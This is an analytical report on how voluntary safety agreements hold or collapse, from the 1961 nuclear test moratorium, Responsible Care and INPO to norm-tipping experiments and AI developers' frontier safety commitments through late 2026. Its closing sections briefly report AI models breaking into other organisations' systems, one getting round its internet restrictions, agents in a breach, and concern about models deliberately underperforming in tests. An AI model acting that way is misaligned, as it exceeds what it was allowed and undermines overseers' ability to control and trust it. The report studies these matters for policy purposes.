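The moratorium lasted nearly three years. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced on the radio that it would resume testing. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records that American officials knew from intelligence that the announcement was coming and published a reply about two hours after it. The Soviet tests began on 1 September. The United States tested a bomb underground on 15 September and resumed tests in the atmosphere on 25 April 1962.

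The American exit was largely a reaction to the Soviet one. President Kennedy said the Soviet Union had "forced" the decision by resuming tests without warning after much preparation, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. The first American test came fourteen days after the first Soviet one, which fits that explanation. But Kennedy was already considering new tests, and Burr and Montford (2003) describe pressure to resume on both sides, including from Americans who wanted small battlefield weapons. The United States might have left eventually even if the Soviet Union had not, although probably not that September.

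Kennedy's complaint about preparation points to a weakness in the agreement. Each side could detect the other's explosions but not, reliably, its preparations for them. The Soviet Union could therefore prepare while appearing to comply, and the United States took almost eight months to return to atmospheric testing. This is close to the secret head start in Fudenberg and Koh's race model.

In August 1963 the governments restored part of the restraint by signing a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Unlike their first agreement, the treaty was legally binding, and it covered the tests that were easiest to detect from abroad.

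### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded by creating a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. The codes did not say how far a firm should cut its pollution. Firms assessed their own progress, nobody outside had to check it, and the association had expelled no member for falling short.

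This programme did not collapse. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, count 130 participating firms in their sample in 1990 and 160 in 1996. To test whether these firms also polluted less, they used government records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

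The dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than other firms. The difference was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where firms' yearly improvement had a standard deviation of 0.40. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between individual firms, it was no longer statistically significant. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme made members worse, but they found no sign that it made them better.

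King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. They suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards non-members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise the study for not fully accounting for firms' choice of whether to join. They used pressures on a firm's other plants to separate the effect of joining from the characteristics of the firms that joined. They also found no reduction in pollution from membership across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 per cent higher than that of comparable firms.

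The results for accidents are more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that participation in the programme improved safety. The programme made outside certification compulsory in 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that this had no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

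Members may have stayed because the programme protected their shared reputation and required little of them. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm harmed the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after firms set up the new self-regulatory body. In the terms of the assurance game, firms gained something by keeping the promise together and gave up little to do so. An agreement like this can last for decades without controlling pollution.

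### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. American nuclear operators responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect every member's plants. *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes INPO's criteria as broader and more demanding than the minimum requirements of the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

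INPO gives plants numerical grades and discusses them with the heads of the operating companies, who can put pressure on a colleague with a poor result. It doesn't publish the grades. Ellis, a former head of INPO, says the system works partly because of the grades, pressure from the industry and the effect on insurance rates. Jack Devanney, a critic of the NRC, writes that it would be almost impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. American law also makes the operators share the cost of a large accident at any of their plants, so each has a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

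The regulator, the NRC, makes INPO's judgements harder to ignore. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A firm that wanted to leave INPO would still have to deal with its insurers and the government.

Wolak and Taylor credit INPO's close monitoring and strong incentives with part of the nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk. Nearly every operator joined INPO, and the NRC also changed its approach after Three Mile Island, so researchers have no comparable group of plants to show how much INPO contributed. The industry also had advantages that others lack. It had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers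 to a competitor that spent less.

### The cases compared

| Agreement | Number of members | Visibility of exit | Penalty for leaving | Legal backing | Speed of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers' ban | Eight board members represented 90% of sales | High, once a commercial aired | Political criticism, refusals by broadcasters | None | Eight months, after 48 years on television |
| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | About 30 | High | Little apart from criticism | None, and a threat of antitrust action against members | Four months to lose about two thirds of members |
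| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | 144 at its peak | High | Loss of some customers, questions from investors | European climate law supported the goal, but not membership | Ten months from first exit to closure |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Three states | High for explosions, low for preparations | Rivals resume testing | None before the 1963 treaty | Two weeks from the first Soviet test to the first American one |
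| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 firms in King and Lenox's sample | High for membership, low for effort | Loss of trade association membership | None for the codes | No collapse |
| INPO | Almost all US nuclear operators | High, through inspections | Trouble with insurers, peers and the regulator | Strong, through the regulator | No collapse |

All four agreements that collapsed had weak legal backing, and others could see when a member left. Responsible Care also had little legal backing, but it survived. Its members had not promised anything as specific as staying off television, and no outside event made membership dangerous. This suggests that penalties matter most when a promise has become hard to keep.

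The number of members doesn't clearly separate the agreements that held from those that collapsed. The moratorium had only three parties and INPO a few dozen at most, yet only INPO lasted. The size of the departing banks mattered more in the banking alliance, where fewer than twenty net departures removed almost half of the assets.

Collective votes made two of the endings more abrupt. Most distillers had not yet advertised on television when their association dropped the ban, and 125 banks still belonged to their alliance shortly before it closed. A vote, unlike a cascade of separate exits, can end the agreement for members that would have stayed.

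### The cases that people remember

These cases overrepresent sudden collapses, because journalists are more likely to write about an exodus of famous banks than about a trade association whose members keep a promise for another year. Suppose 10 of 100 agreements collapse suddenly. If writers cover nine of those collapses and only nine of the other 90 agreements, half of the recorded cases will be collapses, although the true rate is 10 per cent. Slow erosion is especially easy to miss because there is no particular day on which to report it.

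The successful examples are also a biased sample. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) reports that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a co-chairman of the official inquiry suggested that the oil industry might copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). People choose INPO as a model because it worked, and similar bodies that failed early get less attention.

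The two net-zero alliances are also not fully independent cases, because Republican officials attacked both over the same legal issue and members of one could watch what happened to the other. A third climate group, for asset managers, suspended its work in early 2025 shortly after BlackRock left (ESG Dive, 2025). These cases show how one political campaign can affect several agreements, but they provide little evidence of how often voluntary agreements fail in general.

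A better study would list every agreement that firms made in a given period and follow all of them. Surveys of cartels come closer to this. Until someone does the same for safety and environmental promises, these cases can show how a collapse happens, but not how likely it is.

### What carries over to AI developers

As with the distillers, a few large companies matter most among AI developers, and each can easily see when a rival publicly leaves an agreement. AI developers also compete for customers, which nuclear operators mostly did not, so a body like INPO would face stronger commercial pressure.

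Hidden preparation was a problem for the nuclear test moratorium, and it is also a problem for AI commitments, because a developer can change its plans long before its rivals notice. Governments can look for nuclear tests with satellites and seismometers, but they have no equally simple way to check how carefully a company evaluated a model.

Antitrust law is a risk for AI developers, as it was for the insurers. The insurers had joined an organisation to coordinate their behaviour, which gave their opponents something to challenge. AI developers mostly publish separate policies, which probably exposes them less. A formal agreement to slow down together would bring them closer to the insurers' position, and a legal challenge could then affect every member at once.

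Because developers have separate policies, no board can repeal all of them with one vote, which removes one cause of sudden collapse. But nobody has the job of persuading a wavering developer to stay, or of telling the others what its exit does and doesn't mean.

Some of the forces that held other agreements together are weak in AI. Broadcasters kept most liquor commercials off national television after distillers ended their voluntary ban, but AI developers sell largely through their own websites and apps, where no third party can refuse the product. Unlike nuclear operators, they do not share liability for one another's accidents. They may share a reputation, as chemical firms did after Bhopal, and a serious accident at one developer could make the others more willing to support common rules. However, Responsible Care shows that firms can repair a shared reputation without doing much about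 the problem that damaged it.

Another difference is that developers' promises concern their next models, whereas net-zero banks had promised results for 2050 and had hardly changed their lending before they left. Breaking the developers' promises in practice could therefore deprive the public of real protection within months.

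## Experiments on how norms break

Researchers can't rerun the collapse of an industry agreement with one condition changed, but in a laboratory they can set up the same small society many times, vary the size of a dissenting minority or the news people receive, and count how often the norm breaks. But the participants are mostly students and people recruited online, who have much less at stake than the board of an AI company.

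### How large a minority has to be

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired the members of a group at random, showed each pair a picture of a face and asked both people to name it. They earned money if they typed the same name and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different name.

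In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members, and the old name survived in all five. By the end, only 6 per cent of the other members on average used the new one. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and most members adopted the new name every time. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

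This supports the threshold models, because a tiny difference in the size of the minority reversed the outcome. The figure of 25 per cent is less secure, and Centola and colleagues do not expect it to be universal. In their model, the minority needed is smaller if people remember only a few past encounters, and slightly larger if they are attached to the old convention. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) generalises an earlier model and suggests that much smaller minorities may be enough.

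Among twelve developers, 25 per cent would be three firms. But people in the experiment only wanted to match their partners, and neither name was better than the other. A developer that drops a safety promise also saves the cost of keeping it, so fewer than three exits might be enough to make the others follow. The same effect could also help after a collapse, since a few developers that kept testing at their own expense, whatever the others did, might eventually bring some of them back.

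### A norm that most people want to leave

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a norm that gradually becomes costly. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, usually of 20. In each round, every student met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm in every group. Then, one by one, the students started to earn more from green, until nearly all of them would have gained if the whole group had switched to green.

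Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger for a student whose colour was rare in the group. The first students to leave blue therefore paid the most. The tipping threshold is the share of the group that must have left blue before it pays others to follow, even if they expect to influence nobody. If b is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty, the threshold is

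0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

When b is 40 per cent of p, for example, the threshold is 30 per cent. The researchers ran nine versions of the experiment.

| Version | Tipping threshold | Groups that abandoned blue |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
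| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| A poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |

A threshold model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions of the experiment. The researchers had estimated two of the model's parameters from the same experiment, so this accuracy partly reflects fitting. However, the model also did well when they estimated it on half of the versions and applied it to the others.

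In the baseline groups, the share choosing green never rose above 20 per cent, according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*. The norm persisted after the conditions that created it had gone, as the gradual model with hysteresis predicts. When the students could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, even though this kept them following a norm that most no longer wanted. Andreoni and colleagues think the students were trying to avoid the cost of a messy transition.

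The poll and the public information changed nobody's payoffs, yet nine of those twelve groups abandoned blue, compared with none in the baseline. (VoxEU reports ten.) This is strong evidence that a shock to beliefs can be enough to break a norm. All the students already knew how quickly preferences were changing, so they can't have learned much from the poll. It probably worked because everyone saw the same result at the same time. A survey showing that most AI developers privately wanted to drop a commitment might have the same effect, even if the cost of keeping it had not changed.

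When news was faster, however, students could quickly see that most others still chose blue, and they made fewer attempts to start a change. Visibility can therefore protect a norm while most people still follow it.

The experiment may understate how easily competitive commitments break. Most of the students who left blue early would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, and they tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* also notes that moving first often puts people at a disadvantage, even when everyone has a reason to change. But the first developer to drop a safety promise may win customers from the others, so it would not need to be unusually bold.

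### A test of global games

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, tested whether people switch from one choice to the other at the point that global game theory predicts. They ran 29 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students.

Option A paid a guaranteed 20 or 50 points. Option B paid Y points if enough of the fifteen participants chose it, and nothing otherwise. Y varied from 10 to 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to choose B for it to pay. In the most common version, B required nine people when Y was 45 and five when Y was 62. In 14 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 15 each person saw a private estimate of Y that could be wrong by up to 10.

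The researchers were modelling currency attacks, with B as the attack. In a safety commitment, B corresponds to keeping the promise, which benefits a developer only if enough rivals keep it too, and A to dropping it. A lower switching point therefore means people are more willing to rely on one another. The table uses figures from Heinemann's *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games* for the most common version.

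| Value of Y at which people switch to B | A pays 20 | A pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, private information | 42 | 66 |
| Observed, private information | 42 | 54 |
| Predicted, public information | 44 | 64 |
| Observed, public information | 38 | 53 |

More than 90 per cent of the students followed a rule of this kind, choosing B only when the number they saw was above some level. They also became more cautious when A paid more or when B needed more people, as the theory predicts. But when A paid 50, they switched to B at a much lower number than predicted. The experiment supports the logic of global games better than it supports the theory's exact numbers. In the assurance game used earlier, firms abandon a promise once it costs more than 5, but real groups might keep it at a somewhat higher cost.

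Outcomes were easier to predict when information was public, although some economists had feared that precise public information would make them unpredictable. In an earlier version of the paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), a single value of Y cleanly separated B's successes from its failures in 24 of 26 cases with public information, but in only 9 of 24 with private information. Public signals can still mislead people. Fehr and Heinemann found that conspicuous random signals unrelated to anyone's payoffs could determine how people coordinated.

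Past experience also affected the switching point, which the basic theory doesn't predict. When A paid 20, the switching point was about five points lower in groups that had first played the version in which A paid 50. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that these groups had learned to trust their ability to coordinate. They also describe earlier experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues, in which pairs of players reached the best joint outcome even in unfavourable conditions. Groups of 14 to 16 did so only after they had coordinated well in another version of the game. The number of frontier developers is between these two group sizes.

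### Decay without a shock

Cooperation can also decline without a minority or public event to trigger it. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) studied 140 students in Zurich. Each had 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to their group of four. A contributed token was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, so a selfish student would keep all 20.

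The researchers first asked each student how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. About 55 per cent were conditional cooperators, who gave more if others gave more, and 23 per cent gave nothing no matter what the others did. The students then played ten rounds with changing partners, and contributions fell steadily.

Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that most conditional cooperators wanted to give slightly less than they expected others to give. This was enough to bring contributions down, and free riders were not the main reason for the decline. For example, if everyone gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, an average contribution of 10 tokens in the first round falls to 1.3 by the tenth.

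This result supports erosion rather than collapse. It also shows that a group can fail to cooperate even if most of its members sincerely want to. A competitor clause that lets a developer match its rivals' safeguards could produce the same decline if every firm slightly underestimates what the others are doing. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival works against this decline. But the students changed partners every round, so they had little chance to build a reputation or punish anyone in particular, whereas developers face the same few rivals for years.

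### What people will say after a public event

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, studied how quickly news can change what people will do openly. Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, they asked more than 400 online participants in strongly Republican states whether to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others knew a researcher might contact them about their answers.

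In private, 54 per cent authorised the donation, but only 34 per cent did so when a researcher might contact them. The gap almost vanished among participants who had first read that Donald Trump was certain to win their state, at 47 per cent and 46 per cent respectively. After the election, the gap had also closed among people who had not read that message.

The news made people who were already hostile to immigration more willing to show it, but it did not make people more hostile in private. This fits Kuran's account of hidden preferences. A rival's exit or the repeal of a safety law could similarly free executives to say that they had always found a promise too strict. The experiment does not show a cascade, because the participants could not see one another's answers. It also measured what people would express, so it is better evidence about changes in companies' statements than about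 changes in their testing.

### When shared danger strengthens a norm

A shock can also make people cooperate more. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms and promote cooperation* (Szekely and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 people played a group game over 30 days. Each member decided how much to contribute to their group's common fund. If the group gave too little in total, all its members risked losing the money they had kept. The researchers varied this risk between groups and changed it partway through.

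Higher risk led to stronger norms of contributing, which also eroded less when the risk later changed. This counts against any model in which bad news always pushes a group towards collapse. The finding agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms can keep to a safe pace when they face a large enough risk of losing everything. Hysteresis might even help, since a norm that formed under serious danger could outlast the danger.

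The participants knew how large the risk was and faced it equally. AI developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, and much of the harm would fall on people outside the companies. An accident is more likely to strengthen their commitments if it convinces all of them that they themselves are in danger.

### Two players in an AI race

The experiment closest to the developers' situation is in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, July 2026). Each participant ran an imaginary company and raced one rival. In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round.

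The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than it could earn in a round. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of its choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If half of its choices had been unsafe and the maximum was 90 per cent, the chance was 45 per cent.

Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected participants to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and to act in line with their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main regressions cover 338 people in 172 pairs. Neither hypothesis held, and about 56 per cent of choices were unsafe at both levels of risk.

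When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 64 per cent of choices were unsafe. This is weak evidence that lower risk encourages unsafe play, because the researchers added the 10 per cent version later and recruited a different mix of people for it. South Africans made up 69 per cent of its participants, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. Once the regressions controlled for nationality and other differences, the effect of risk was no longer statistically significant.

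The researchers then explored what else could explain the choices and found that the rival's previous move had the strongest effect. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this raises the chance of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 70 per cent. A different model, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, gave an estimate less than half as large that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

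The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices if both companies had played safely in the previous round, but this was statistically significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). If both had just played unsafely, the player in front was slightly more likely to choose unsafely again, according to the estimates. This may be because reckless players tend to take the lead.

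The players' response to a rival's last move supports the models of retaliation in repeated competition. It also resembles one step in a cascade, although a two-player game can't show whether an exit would spread through an industry. The weak response to risk doesn't contradict Szekely and colleagues, because their participants faced a shared loss, while only the winner of the AI race could suffer a setback. Real developers face some of both kinds of risk.

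### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same race that August. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, made unsafe choices 22 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively.

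GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafely 54 per cent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 per cent, but the rival's previous move, by far the best predictor of human choices, was of little use in predicting the model's. Describing the player as a company executive who liked risk, rather than one who avoided it, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

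Correct-looking moves did not show that a model could follow the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested.

These results are therefore not evidence for or against any model of how developers behave. They show that researchers can't simply replace company boards with language models in a simulation, because the choice of language model and a sentence of description could determine whether the commitment survived.

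### From students to company boards

These effects are more likely to carry over to companies in direction than in size. Executives can also react to a rival's defection, or keep a promise because they expect others to keep theirs. But the experiments give no reason to think that the minority of developers needed would be 25 per cent, or that a rival's unsafe release would multiply the odds of another by 2.4.

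Much higher stakes could make developers less willing to rely on one another. Heinemann reports two sessions in which a point was worth a euro in selected decisions, so a single choice could earn a student up to 90 euros. With public information, these students switched to the risky joint option at 47 when the safe option paid 20 and at 57 when it paid 50, compared with 38 and 53 in the ordinary sessions. The shift was larger with private information. Two sessions are very little evidence, but they suggest that students playing for small sums may be more trusting than a board with billions of dollars at risk.

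Companies also differ from one another far more than the participants did. Centola and colleagues gave their confederates no more power than anyone else, whereas the exit of a leading developer would matter more than that of a minor one. Having only a few firms also makes the outcome less certain. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, half of the smaller groups abandoned the old norm under conditions in which none of the groups of the usual size did.

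Boards have some protections the students lacked. They can take legal advice, talk to their rivals within the limits of antitrust law, and think through how others will respond before they act. Their staff and customers may also object to a broken promise. These protections could slow or stop a cascade, but a board that has written a competitor clause has already thought through part of the decision and may need less time to abandon its commitment.

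The experiments provide the least evidence about recovery. Most ended soon after the norm broke or survived, so they could not show whether the group would have restored a broken norm under better conditions. A more useful test for AI commitments would have five to ten companies of unequal size, partly hidden progress and a shared danger. The researchers would raise the cost of keeping a promise until the companies abandoned it, then lower the cost again. If the companies returned at the same cost at which they had left, that would be evidence against hysteresis. To distinguish a cascade from a common cause, the researchers could hide the first exit from some groups and announce it to others.

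## What has happened to AI developers' commitments, and which models fit

AI developers have both strengthened and weakened their safety commitments since 2023. The table separates what companies wrote from what they did, because one often changed without the other.

| Date | Who | Text | Conduct | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 – July 2024 | Sixteen companies | Make eight promises at the White House | Score 52% on average for public evidence of compliance | A bridge to regulation |
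| September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes the first safety framework, with a promise to pause | No pause | To discipline itself and encourage rivals |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Promise in Seoul to halt if they cannot control a risk | Twelve developers have frameworks by December 2025 | Preparation for regulation, according to an xAI adviser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Widens its competitor clause and allows more time between tests | Discloses that it finished one round of tests three days late | Avoiding rushed tests |
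| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adds a competitor clause and narrows the risks it covers | No known use of the clause | A sharper focus on the most severe risks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | No major change | Releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards | It could not show that the risk was low |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause | Keeps existing safeguards and holds back its Mythos model until June | Pausing alone would let less careful rivals lead |
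| August 2026 | OpenAI | Begins rewriting its framework | Reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face breach and a new model's hacking ability |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Promise to give outside evaluators broad access | Anthropic has since begun working with them | Faster progress and the Hugging Face breach, according to Anthropic |
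| 20 September – 1 October 2026 | OpenAI | No change | Pauses frontier training | A model got round its internet restrictions |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | No change | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of its safety standards |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Sign the White House Accord | Nothing due yet | A starting point for industry standards, according to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg |
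| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Promises a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve AI capabilities | Delays training its next model and pauses general release of new advanced models | A higher standard of safety |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI | Proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | None yet | Keeping AI under human control |
| 3 December 2026 | The six Accord companies | Set deadlines | First steps due by 31 December | Putting the Accord into effect |

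Compliance was patchy from the start. In the published version of their study, Wang and colleagues gave the companies that signed the White House commitments an average score of 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve framework documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the scores are not low only because the field is young.

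The July 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which covers both documents and conduct, shows a decline over about half a year but not a collapse. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four received lower grades, three received the same grade and Meta received a higher one. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and xAI fell from D to F.

### How the written promises weakened

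OpenAI's April 2025 revision is hard to classify as weaker or stronger. Besides adding the competitor clause, OpenAI moved AI persuasion risks from the framework to its other policies. But it tightened its definition of adequate safeguards and began studying new dangers, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests.

Before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They note that outsiders can't easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation unless companies publish a log of changes with the reasons for them.

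The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous capabilities. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the institute's grades, but it matters less for the finding about pledges, because anyone can check the texts.

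The same four companies also abandoned their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. These bans concerned a different kind of risk, but the change again took years rather than weeks.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic gave four reasons for the change on 24 February 2026: pausing alone would be a disadvantage, the strictest safeguards were difficult to build alone, ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others to act, and the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic said that it could have kept its old structure by defining the strictest safeguards loosely, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

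The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", in remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at GovAI, reacted negatively at first but became more positive after studying Anthropic's new policy. The company had not lowered any existing safeguard. It had also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Williams and Freund thought it better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that would have required expensive safeguards or a pause.

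Williams and Freund still saw losses. Anthropic's commitment to protect against theft by foreign governments became a recommendation for the whole industry. The new policy also dropped the requirement for a formal safety argument once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, but the promise to pause made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. They doubted that a report admitting to a high risk would provoke the same reaction.

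A statement by critics of Anthropic, announced on 18 November in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI and adds that the company "races to build it first". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement's organisers also cited the February change.

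The critics and GovAI are partly judging different things. GovAI's reassurance concerns the safeguards Anthropic already had, while the critics worry about what the company will do with more powerful models. Investors seemed untroubled by either issue. Anthropic's shares began trading the day after the statement, following an offering that raised $81 billion, so the company could evidently withstand any damage to its reputation from dropping the promise.

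### Whether rivals followed

GovAI researchers worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. As of early December, no developer appears to have publicly cited the change as a reason for dropping a promise to pause.

The Safety Index can't settle the matter because its researchers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, 99 days after Anthropic's change, and its summary does not date each company's retreat. Several of the relevant texts predate Anthropic's change, including the first competitor clauses of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic had widened its own clause before any of these appeared, and that could have influenced them, but Google DeepMind and Meta also faced the deadline for the Seoul signers.

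The companies may simply have reached the same conclusion. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

OpenAI's competitor clause depends on a rival's safeguards, and Anthropic had kept its own, so Anthropic's change might not have triggered the clause. The lack of an obvious reaction is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if Anthropic removed its safeguards.

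### Pauses, promises and the Accord

In mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported the option of a pause, but none promised to pause first. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, did so together under verifiable terms.

Then several companies found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. Google's incidents happened in May, and the company disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

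OpenAI slowed down first. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on models the company planned to release. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that uses about 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it monitors. Its rivals did not follow straight away. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, and the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes Meta as accelerating.

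Calls for a slower industry followed the next month. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry slows down. The next day, an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that the company was acting irresponsibly. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) said that by 11 September Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

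In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face breach could do catastrophic damage. The same day, Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit evaluators. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, while Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the direction but thought the details needed work. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

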